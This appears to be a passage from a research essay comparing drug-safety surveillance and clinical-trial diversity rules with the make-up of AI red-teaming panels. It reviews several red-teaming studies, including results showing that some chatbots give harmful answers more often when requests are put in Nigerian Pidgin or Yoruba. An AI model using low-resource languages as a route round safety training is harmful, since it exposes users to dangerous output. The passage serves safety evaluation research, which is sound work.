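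Missing information explains some of the failures. Of the FAERS reports, 89% gave the patient's sex, but only 58% gave the age and 21% the weight. Mahaux and colleagues had no access to the written descriptions of the cases, so they had to infer pregnancy from coded terms and could identify it in just 0.5% of reports. They inferred illnesses from the reasons given for prescribing each drug, and most reports gave only one reason, so a report about a sleeping pill could easily omit the patient's kidney disease.

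The screen also missed some examples because it looks at one patient characteristic at a time, and in 59% of the examples the risk depended on a combination. In a later analysis, Mahaux and colleagues excluded these examples, along with those in which only one group could take the drug or have the reaction. The looser rule then found two of the remaining 11. Seven of the nine it missed had too few reports for a reliable result.

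The detection rate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because PRAC had only discussed these risks, and some may not be real, so failing to detect those would not be an error. It could be too high because Mahaux and colleagues dropped seven examples for which FAERS contained no report of that drug and event in the relevant subgroup. If those count as misses, the looser rule found 14 of 34, or 41%. The single success for pregnancy was gestational diabetes, which only pregnant women can have, so it is poor evidence that the method can identify a higher risk in pregnancy.

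The researchers also left out 12 examples in which a drug taken during pregnancy might harm the child, because Sandberg and colleagues' screen does not cover them and reports rarely link a mother's record to her baby's. Thalidomide caused this kind of harm. Genetic risks are also hard to detect because reports seldom include a patient's genes. Anyone searching FAERS for the severe skin reactions to carbamazepine could not identify carriers of HLA-B\*15:02 and would need a proxy such as country, which 98% of reports give.

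Mahaux and colleagues suggest adding data from electronic health records, particularly for pregnancy and illness. These records would also help with reactions that are never reported, a problem that no statistical rule can solve.

### Who files the reports

The people who send in reports are, in effect, a panel that nobody selected. The FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting* summarises a study by Munoz, Dal Pan and colleagues (2024), which calculated each US county's rate of reports sent directly to the FDA by consumers, such as patients and carers, between 2011 and 2015. The lowest quarter of counties had fewer than 5.5 reports per 100,000 residents over the five years, while the highest quarter had more than 17.6.

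The counties with the highest reporting rates had higher household incomes, more primary care doctors and a larger share of white residents. They had smaller shares of Hispanic, American Indian or Alaska Native, and rural residents. Among counties with at least 20,000 residents, those with the highest rates also had a smaller share of Black residents. In Texas, many of the lowest rates were along the Mexican border, where fewer people spoke English well and more were in poor health.

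Several of these characteristics often occur together, so the researchers also analysed them jointly. Reporting was still lower in counties with more rural residents, more people with limited English, more American Indian or Alaska Native residents or more children. It was higher where more residents were female or over 65. The number of prescriptions per resident made no difference in this analysis, so lower drug use probably does not explain the gaps. The findings on health insurance were inconsistent. Nationally, counties with more uninsured people reported more, but in northern Texas low reporting was associated with a lack of insurance.

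This study compares counties, so it cannot show that a Navajo patient, for instance, is less likely to report a reaction than a white neighbour. It also leaves out reports that came through doctors or manufacturers, which might be more evenly spread or have gaps of their own. Nobody knows how many reactions each county actually had. The FDA's explanation is that some people haven't heard of the system or don't know how to use it, especially if they speak little English or rarely see a doctor. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

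Low reporting can hide a disproportionate reaction by making the estimate less certain. If members of a group report every kind of event a third as often as other people, the observed and expected numbers for that group both fall to a third. The ratio between them stays the same, but it is less certain because the numbers are smaller. In the amoxicillin example, men had 26 reports against 7 expected. With a third as many, they would have had about 9 against 2.3, and the lower limit of the IC would have dropped below 0, removing the alert even though men reacted just as often.

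When an analysis pools all subgroups, a group that files few reports adds little to the total, so a reaction confined to that group could go unnoticed. Many reports of AI incidents are voluntary too, and could be skewed in the same way.

### Setting enrolment goals in advance

Because monitoring after approval has these gaps, US lawmakers tried to bring more of the affected groups into trials beforehand. Section 3601 of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires companies running most drug and device trials to submit a diversity action plan. The requirement applies only to trials that begin enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA issues final guidance on the plans (Siddiqui and Livornese, 2023, *Under FDORA, FDA to Require Most Drug and Device Trials to Submit*).

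The FDA published a draft of that guidance in June 2024. Companies would set enrolment goals by age, ethnicity, sex and race, justify them and explain how they planned to meet them, though the FDA could waive the requirement. *FDA issues diversity action plan draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reported that the agency had focused on phase 3 trials. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said that earlier trials were usually too small to ensure diversity easily. But GAO had found the clearest shortage of women in those early trials.

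The FDA then removed the draft from its website without notice or explanation. According to AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* (2025), people noticed on 23 January 2025, days after President Trump signed executive orders against diversity programmes and what he called "gender ideology". On 29 January the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, told all agencies to take down material promoting gender ideology, and health agencies removed many more pages.

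Doctors for America, a group of physicians, sued, and included the page on diversity action plans in its request to the court (Doctors for America, 2025). On 11 February, in *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, Judge Bates (2025) ordered the agencies to restore the listed pages by the end of that day. One of the doctors had told him that she struggled to evaluate the evidence behind the FDA's approvals without the agency's material on trials. Clinical Trials Arena reported that in July he ruled that the removals were unlawful, partly because the government had acted hastily and without proper reasons.

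The ruling did not require the FDA to finish the guidance or agree with it. The agencies had added disclaimers to the restored pages, and Bates found that the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge the disclaimers. The government did not appeal by the deadline, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*.

In August 2026 the page for the FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) still described the document as a draft and "not for implementation". A notice above the summary said that the page "does not reflect reality" and that the administration rejects it. The legal deadline for a final version had passed in June 2025. The requirement remains in the U.S. Code's *Drugs and Devices* subchapter, but a note delays its application, so companies will not have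 to comply until the FDA finalises the guidance or Congress changes the law. BioCentury's *FDA clinical trial diversity policies in limbo* (2025) had warned that the agency might have no authority to demand plans without a final version.

The FDA's *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), issued in final form that December, makes recommendations and does not require action plans, so it can't be the final guidance that would bring the 2022 duty into force. Some commentary treats it as the replacement for the earlier diversity guidance, and it covers some of the same ground. But it has a different docket number, and it revises 2020 guidance that the FDA wrote under a 2017 law. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), a law firm's analysis, sets out this history, although it also calls the earlier diversity guidance "obsolete".

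The FDA has dropped the word "diversity" but kept much of its advice. It still recommends enrolling enough women to detect clinically meaningful differences from men, and including ethnic groups that trials often under-enrol. In January 2026 it also reissued separate guidance on enrolling women, with references to gender and diversity removed (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references*).

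In one respect, the December guidance may be better suited to finding reactions than the 2024 draft, because it puts more emphasis on people with failing organs, several illnesses or very high or low weight. These traits are often closer to the cause of a reaction than sex or ethnicity. A trial of benoxaprofen, for example, could have met a goal for age while excluding the frailest elderly patients.

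King & Spalding point out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide whether a difference between subgroups is real or due to chance. More enrolment would not fill this gap. At present the agency tends to ask for further studies after approval, when members of the subgroup are already taking the drug.

### Whether enrolment rules changed what was found

There is only a little indirect evidence on this. The 2022 requirement cannot have had an effect of its own, because no trial has yet had to comply with it. Hundreds of companies submitted plans voluntarily, according to an FDA report to Congress that AJMC cites, but the number of plans does not show whether enrolment changed or whether investigators found more reactions.

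The FDA's 1993 decision to let women back into early trials has had much longer to take effect. But GAO's figures don't compare the reactions found before and after it, and better heart-rhythm tests could explain the later fall in drug withdrawals just as well.

A more direct test would count the warnings about particular subgroups for drugs approved before and after a rule took effect. If broader enrolment had helped, more of these warnings should appear on a drug's first label and fewer should be added after years of use. Researchers would have to allow for better genetic tests and for changes in the kinds of drug that companies develop. No published study seems to have done this.

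## Where a panel's make-up can affect which AI failures are found

The developer of an AI system learns of a failure only if four things happen. Someone writes a prompt that can trigger it, the model fails, a rater recognises the failure, and the finding survives averaging and reporting. The chance of discovery is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

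P(discovery) = P(written) × P(model fails) × P(recognised) × P(reported)

*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) mentions the word "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. Suppose a chatbot sometimes uses it when Brazilians ask about waiting in line. As an illustration with invented figures, there is a 20% chance that anyone on the panel asks about queues in Portuguese, a 50% chance that the model then uses the word, a 25% chance that a rater knows its Brazilian meaning, and a 40% chance that the finding reaches the report. The chance that the failure is found and reported is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 1%.

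If Brazilian raters raise the chance of recognition to 100%, the chance of discovery rises only to 4%, because usually nobody has asked the question. If Brazilian prompt writers also raise the chance that someone asks it to 80%, the chance of discovery rises to 16%. Every step must be possible for the failure to be found, so 10,000 prompts about queues won't reveal it if no rater knows the slur. A company could therefore broaden only its group of prompt writers, see no benefit, and wrongly conclude that breadth is useless.

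The panel's make-up matters most directly to writing prompts and recognizing failures. It can also affect reporting, since one rater's objection may disappear when a company averages the scores. It should rarely affect whether the model fails on a given prompt, because a text model receives the same words whoever types them. Exceptions are voice assistants, where the tester's accent is part of the input, and chatbots that draw on the user's earlier conversations. Otherwise, the way to trigger more failures with a given prompt is to run it repeatedly, because a model's answers can vary. If a prompt triggers a failure one time in ten, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing it at least once.

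### Who corresponds to the trial participant

AI testers have a different role from patients in a trial, although an organiser recruits both. A patient takes the drug and suffers any harm it causes. A prompt writer chooses what to expose the model to, much as an investigator chooses a dose, and the failures the writer finds usually harm somebody else.

| Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Investigator, who chooses the exposure | Prompt writer |
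| Doctor, who judges whether an event counts as harm | Rater |
| Participant, in whose body the harm occurs | User, or a prompt that stands in for one |

An AI system's user is the closest equivalent to a clinical trial participant, but red-teaming seldom involves ordinary users, so prompts stand in for them. A prompt conveys the traits that a model can respond to, such as the user's language and any age or illness the user mentions.

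A group's enrolment in a trial therefore corresponds to the number of prompts like those its members would write. If 300 prompts in Basque produce no failures, then by the rule of three the failure rate on such prompts is probably below 1%, even if one person wrote them all. But the rule assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what Basque speakers ask, and one person's prompts may not be. Recruiting more Basque speakers would make that assumption more plausible.

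Broadening a panel is therefore more like hiring a wider range of investigators than enrolling a wider range of patients. Trials miss reactions when they enrol too few members of a group, but this alone does not show that red teams with too few testers from that group miss failures.

### Harm in the output and harm in the person

How well the comparison with clinical trials holds depends on where the harm can be observed. Some harms are visible in the output. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol, anyone with the right knowledge can spot the mistake by reading the reply. Other harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, develop in a person over time. A rater who reads the replies one by one may miss these harms because each reply seems kind and helpful.

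Weidinger and colleagues point out that raters can check an output's factual accuracy, but that finding out whether people believe misinformation requires studying people, and finding out how it spreads requires studying the wider system. According to a survey they cite, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the AI system.

A tester from an affected group can teach other testers to recognise output that is harmful to that group. But when the harm is an effect on the user, such as distress, the evidence is the user's own reaction, which nobody else can supply. Finding this kind of harm therefore depends on how many people from the group take part, as it does in a clinical trial. If a chatbot causes lasting distress in 1 teenager in 200, a study of 150 teenagers could easily miss it, however many prompts engineers have tried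 beforehand.

Some AI evaluations do study their participants, as clinical trials do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for studies that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. It warns against relying on convenience samples or on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. It also describes difficulties that drug trials seldom face, which can include the developer updating the model halfway through and people in the control group using a chatbot on their own.

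Red-teamers mostly look for harms in the model's output. To find these, a company can recruit testers from the affected group or tell its existing testers what to look for, a choice that drug investigators don't have.

### Ten testers and one failure

Suppose ten testers from group A each have a 1% chance of both triggering and recognising a particular failure. By the formula used for drug reactions, the panel's chance of finding it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

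If two of the ten testers are instead members of group B, those two each have a 20% chance of finding the failure, because it involves something they know well, such as their dialect. The panel misses the failure only if all ten testers miss it, so its chance of finding it is 1 − (0.99^8 × 0.8^2), or 41%. A panel drawn only from group A would need about 52 people to have the same chance.

Instead, the company could keep its original ten testers and tell them where to look. If this raises each tester's chance to 15%, the panel's chance becomes 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%.

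| Panel | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|
| Ten from A | 10% |
| Eight from A, two from B | 41% |
| Ten from A, told where to look | 80% |
| Eight from A, told where to look, and two from B | 83% |

Instructions help so much here because they improve all ten testers. Raising each tester's chance of finding the failure to about 5% would match the panel with two members of group B. Once the testers have good instructions, replacing two of them with members of group B adds only three percentage points.

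But whoever writes the instructions needs to know roughly what the failure is, so a panel's breadth matters most for failures that nobody has listed. Breadth can also improve later instructions, because a member of group B who finds the failure can describe it to everyone else.

If members of group A find a failure 20% of the time and members of group B find it only 1% of the time, replacing testers lowers the panel's chance of finding it from 89% to 84%. This loss is much smaller than the 31-point gain on the other failure, because the last two testers from group A would mostly have repeated what the first eight found. A small group may therefore deserve a larger share of the panel than its share of the population. Bergman and colleagues similarly argue that the amount of test data needed to cover how a community uses hate speech does not necessarily depend on the community's size.

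The result depends heavily on the invented 20%. If group B's chance were only 2%, the mixed panel would have an 11% chance of finding the failure, barely higher than the original panel's. The calculation also assumes that the testers succeed or fail independently. If the two members of group B always found or missed the same failures, the mixed panel's chance would be 26% instead of 41%.

### When two different testers beat two similar ones

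Software engineers faced this kind of dependence when they built critical systems from several programs, each written by a separate team, in the hope that when one program failed, another would work. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

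Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985: some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is an average over inputs and Var, the variance, measures how much their difficulty varies. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

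Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B. The chance that both programs fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs can then fail on the same input less often than independent ones would.

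Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to red-teaming. They proved that repeating a method brings diminishing returns. If θ_A is the chance that method A misses a given fault, then a fault that A has missed once probably has a high θ_A, which makes it hard for A to find on another try.

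They also proved that using two different methods once each is better than using either one twice, provided that the methods are equally good when used twice. This is because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² is positive whenever the methods differ, and expanding it gives E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²] > 2E[θ_A θ_B]. If the two terms on the left are equal, each must be larger than E[θ_A θ_B], the share of faults that both methods miss.

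Their data came from computer science students, whom the experimenters had trained either to check the code of railway signalling programs or to test how the programs behaved. Each of the two programs contained eight planted faults, and the analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. In Program 2, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the checkers missed, while 81% of the checkers missed another that escaped only 28% of the testers. From these individual results, the researchers calculated what share of the faults each combination would miss:

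| Combination | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

This is a good argument for mixing people who search differently, but the students differed in training and task, not demographic group. The model also assumes that whether one person finds a given fault does not affect whether another does. Red-teamers who share prompt templates would violate this assumption.

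Replacing a tester with one from a different group can make a panel worse if the new tester is weaker overall. Suppose there are two equally common faults. Testers from group A miss the first 20% of the time and the second 40%, while testers from group B miss the first 90% of the time and the second 30%. Two testers from group A would both miss 10% of the faults on average, but one from each group would both miss 15%, even though the group B tester is better at finding the second fault.

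The guarantee also covers only tasks where one success is enough, such as finding a prompt that exposes a failure. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make a system less reliable if it works only when at least two of its three programs are right. So the theorem does not show that a mixed group of raters who decide by majority will recognise more failures.

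### Estimating what a panel has missed

A company also needs to know how much its panel has left to find. Ecologists face a similar question when they survey insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted their methods to fuzzing, in which one program sends huge numbers of generated inputs to another to make it fail. The chance that the next input reveals something new is approximately

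behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs tried

The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of behaviours seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. If many behaviours have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. In one example, after 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, a fuzzer had taken 447 paths through the code exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path.

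The same estimate could work for a red team. If a panel makes 2,000 attacks and finds 30 failure modes exactly once each, its next attack has about a 1.5% chance of finding a new one. But this applies only to further attacks by the same panel working in the same way. Böhme says his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If a panel writes only in English, a low estimate may mean that the model has few failures left to find or that the panel has run out of ideas. In either case, the estimate is not evidence about failures in Basque.

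*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same fraction to estimate how many users will meet a defect that testing missed. The method works only if the testers' encounters with the software are a random sample of the users' encounters. If a panel leaves out a group that makes up 5% of users, the estimate could fall close to zero even if everyone in that group still meets a failure.

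Even with a representative panel, the fraction is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the fraction averaged 8.1%, slightly above the true average of 7.7%, but it was below the true value in 43% of runs.

A panel that resembles the users therefore gives a company a better estimate of the failures it has missed. But finding as many failures as possible may require extra testers from small demographic groups, and the company would then have to weight its results by each group's actual share of users before making this estimate.

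*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the approach to machine-learning systems and counts conditions with too few tests as well as those with none. Basque, for example, could still count as under-tested after three prompts. But engineers have to decide which conditions to distinguish, and if they do not record language, the gap in Basque will not appear.

### Whether diversity trumps ability

A more famous result offers less support for broad panels than its slogan, "diversity trumps ability", suggests. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated algorithms searching for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each algorithm had three step lengths, between 1 and 20, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. When one got stuck, another continued from the same place. Ten algorithms chosen at random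 did better together than the ten that performed best alone. Hong and Page attributed this to the best performers tending to be similar, and so having less to add to one another.

They also presented a theorem, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that every algorithm sometimes stops short of the highest value, that from any lower point at least one algorithm in the pool can find a higher value, and that one algorithm is better than all the others. If so, a large enough random group does better than an equally large group of the best performers from an even larger random sample.

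Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that this theorem proves little. It was wrong as stated, because it also needs every point to have a different value. The proof relies on unlimited copies of each algorithm, although many copies of one algorithm achieve no more than a single copy. Suppose a pool of 10,000 algorithms contains copies of six kinds. Fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always succeed under the theorem's assumptions. The best fifty will almost certainly all be copies of the single best algorithm, which sometimes fails. The theorem then shows only that all six kinds together do better than the best one alone, which is unsurprising.

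Thompson also reproduced Hong and Page's simulation. Random groups did beat the best performers, but groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the typical random group. She attributed the original result to randomness.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication and analysis, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem's relevance to real democracies. Experiments with people have given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the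 same people worked on a statistical problem.

The theorem fits AI panels poorly in any case. Red-teamers look for many failures instead of one best answer, and they do not usually continue from where a colleague got stuck. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot hold when there are only two options, so the theorem cannot apply to a rater who must choose between "violation" and "no violation". Most importantly, the theorem assumes that someone in the pool can always make progress, but an AI panel may have no member who can find certain failures.

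The diversity Hong and Page describe also concerns how problem-solvers represent a problem and search for answers. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing different kinds of diversity can lead to unjustified inferences. Two testers may try the same prompts or completely different ones, whether or not they share an ethnicity.

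## Whether the prompt writer's background changes which failures are reached

The most direct test is *STAR*, the Google DeepMind study with the more ethnically varied panel. It compared prompt writers who belonged to the group they were attacking (the in-group) with writers who did not (the out-group), and made the same comparison for raters. The writers' background made no clear difference to how often their attacks succeeded, but the raters' background affected how many failures they counted. Because the researchers told every writer which group to target, the study cannot show whether people from different backgrounds would have chosen different targets.

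### When someone else chooses the target

In January 2024, 225 people tried, in English, to make one of Google's chatbots break its rules. They produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each. The writers chose only the topic of each conversation. Automatically generated instructions specified which rule to target, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. For rules on hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also specified a race, a gender or a combination of the two, such as Black women.

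In-group writers carried out half of the attacks on each group, and out-group writers carried out the other half. The researchers thought that people might know the stereotypes about their own group better, and so write attacks closer to those of real malicious users. The success rates were:

| Outcome | In-group writers | Out-group writers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
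| Chatbot broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if background had no effect. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they are in opposite directions. But the estimates are imprecise. Based on ranges calculated from the p-values, in-group writers' true rate for breaking any rule could plausibly be anywhere from 1 percentage point lower than out-group writers' to 13 points higher. For the assigned rule, it could be from 9 points lower to 3 points higher.

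The figure for breaking any rule, assigned or not, may also reflect differences in rating as much as differences in prompt writing. The separate raters judged only the assigned rule, while the writers also recorded whether the chatbot had broken any others. The figure therefore probably depends on the writers' own judgment, and in-group writers may have counted more outputs as failures.

The comparison covered only success rates, so the two sets of writers could have exposed different stereotypes equally often. More importantly, writers told to write about Hispanic women will do so whatever their background. If background matters mainly because it affects what people think to try, assigning targets removes most of its effect. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison, with or without assigned targets.

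### What the same study found about raters

Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. For attacks on a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group, but the researchers also collected some ratings from people outside it for comparison.

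In-group raters decided that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases, and out-group raters in 39% (p = 0.01). *STAR* gives the out-group figure as 30% in its text but as 38% or 39% in its tables. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the rates were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In-group raters objected more often when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and to excuse an answer because it included a disclaimer. Each set of raters noticed some problems that the other tended to overlook, so their judgments differed more than the difference of six percentage points suggests.

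Only 17% of the conversations had both in-group and out-group raters, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations, some of which may have been worse than others. Some disagreement was also unrelated to identity. For example, raters differed on whether a fictional story containing a stereotype promoted that stereotype.

### When writers choose for themselves

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) gave writers much more freedom. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, where students tested systems that generate images from text. For each prompt, a student saw 12 images, submitted any that seemed harmful and explained the problem.

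The researchers compared the results with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier open online challenge that used the same interface. An estimated 57% of its participants were in North America, 20% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America, so at most about 3% were in Africa.

| | Adversarial Nibbler | University students |
|---|---|---|
| People | 104 | 524 |
| Prompt–image pairs submitted | 3,025 | 26,139 |
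| Distinct prompts | 2,396 | 20,553 |
| Languages | 21 | 25 to 55 in each region |
| Prompts with a cultural reference | 74% | 58% |

The students reported failures that the submission form's list of harms did not cover. A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect, expecting a child to touch an elder's feet, but got a child shaking hands. A student in Ghana asked for a man waving and objected that he used his left hand, which people there frown upon. Another asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are a West African people, but the system produced a white man operating on a sheep.

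Other images showed violations of religious rules, laws or taboos. They depicted people entering a temple in sandals, peacocks kept as pets in India, where this is illegal, and Ga fishermen in Ghana at sea on a Tuesday, which their custom forbids.

The sheep is plainly an error, but the sandals are harder to classify because the student had asked for people wearing sandals in a temple and the system drew them. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond to such a request. Counting both as errors will overstate how often the system misinterpreted prompts.

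The examples also differ in whether the tester needed cultural knowledge to write the prompt or to notice the failure. Almost anyone could ask for Indian children greeting their elders, but someone from Texas might see nothing wrong with a handshake. Few people outside West Africa would think of asking for an Ewe surgeon, though anyone would notice the sheep. Because the students both wrote the prompts and judged the images, the study cannot show how much each contributed to what they found.

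At least one kind of failure was not new, because Adversarial Nibbler had already noted images that broke religious rules about food. The analysis of novel harms also used only the comments that students added when the form's categories did not fit. These accompanied 15.3% of submissions overall but only 0.3% in Nigeria, so the researchers left Nigeria out of the analysis. The most useful comparison would count the distinct failure modes in both datasets by the same method, but nobody has done this.

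### How much was due to who the writers were

Only 83 prompts appeared in both datasets. This number is hard to interpret without a second panel of the same kind for comparison, because people rarely write exactly the same sentence, and two panels from the same city might not share many more.

One person also wrote most of the Adversarial Nibbler prompts that were unlike anything the students wrote, so part of the apparent difference between North America and the four regions may come from that person's habits.

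The wider range of languages is partly due to the number of prompts. Each region contributed about twice as many distinct prompts as the online challenge, and a larger collection usually contains more languages. It would be fairer to count the languages in a random sample of 2,396 prompts from each region.

Training is a more serious problem for the comparison. The students first attended workshops on AI harms and brainstormed prompts using local metaphors and symbols that a model might misread. Over the 12 weeks, the research team gave them regular feedback through their supervisors, encouraging them to draw on their own experience, their surroundings and their preferred language, and discouraging repetitive prompts. Participants in the online challenge worked without supervision. North Americans with the same coaching might also have produced more local material, such as prompts about regional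 dishes or the customs of small religious communities.

The share of prompts with a cultural reference was higher in the online challenge. The two groups differed mainly in the kind of reference they made, with the challenge's participants referring more often to art and the students more often to food, places, rituals and social life.

Differences among the four regions are better evidence that background matters, because all the students used the same interface and had similar training. Nigerian students submitted more material about ethnicity and more material that they classed as hate or harassment. Students in Karnataka and Punjab submitted more about religion. Coaching is a less likely explanation here, but it may still have contributed because each university had its own supervisors. Students in Ghana and Nigeria were also paid per prompt, while the Indian universities paid each student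 a fixed amount.

Even this comparison is between regions, whose people differ in language, religion and local knowledge as well as ethnicity. All the participants were university students, so it provides no evidence about age or education. The dataset also contains only images that students submitted as harmful, and without a record of failed attempts, nobody can calculate an attack success rate for any region.

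*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) suggests why background might affect what people look for. It used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how ordinary users search for harmful behaviour in algorithms. Users' own experience of bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted what they found. The study was qualitative, so it did not measure whether a mixed group would find more failures than a uniform one.

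### Language without identity

When a Nigerian student tests a model, the languages they speak may matter more than their background, because safety training in one language does not always work in another. If so, a company might need only a translator rather than a demographically broader panel.

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, test models in English and eight other languages. It told them to write as ordinary users would. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), annotators accepted 1,335 of the answers the experts submitted as biased, of which 69.4% were in regional languages and the rest in English.

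These percentages are shares of the successful attempts. Failure rates can't be calculated without the number of attempts in each language, so the percentages don't show that the models failed more than twice as often in regional languages. The experts may have written more prompts, or better ones, in their first language. IMDA acknowledges that the experts' language skills influenced the result. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the agency ran the challenge again in 2026 with experts from 14 countries.

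The 2024 challenge is better evidence of how priorities differ between countries. Before the testing, experts from each country named the three kinds of bias that concerned them most. Gender was on the lists for China, India, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, but not on those for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The Indian experts also listed caste, and the South Korean experts listed physical appearance. A panel without Indian members might not have thought of caste. But once caste is on the list, others can test for it, and *STAR* suggests replacing "race" with "caste" in its instructions for this purpose.

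Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, came closer to isolating language. They put the same 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Since the content stayed the same, differences in the results should mostly be due to language and the quality of the translation. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request:

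| Model | Attack success in English | In Pidgin | In Yoruba | Yoruba requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

Attack success rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but for only two in Yoruba, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it rose for most models in the Nigerian languages is true only of Pidgin. The average success rate across the six models was 26% in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba.

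The low Yoruba figures mostly reflect the models' failure to understand the requests, not greater safety. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba requests, but it understood only 8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request instead of answering. A drug would look similarly harmless in a trial where most participants never took it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception. It understood 92% of the requests and still gave few harmful answers.

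GPT-4o mini shows the opposite problem. It refused 47% of the requests in English but only 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers more than doubled, rising by 23 percentage points. With about 120 rated answers for each model in each language, differences of less than about 10 points could be chance. An English-speaking panel would have missed this problem no matter how ethnically varied it was.

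The comprehension scores may be unreliable. Annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe of a model that works mainly in English. They may have counted some of its refusals as failures to understand. All six models are also well behind current ones, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

Google Translate produced the first Yoruba translations, which a native-speaking linguist then corrected, and a native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin. A few people with the right language skills could therefore run the whole test. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 228 of the 400 requests themselves because existing English collections did not adequately cover harms specific to Nigeria, such as false claims about its elections and stereotypes about its ethnic groups. They do not report whether these new requests succeeded more often than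 the 172 they adapted, so the benefit of using local knowledge is unmeasured.

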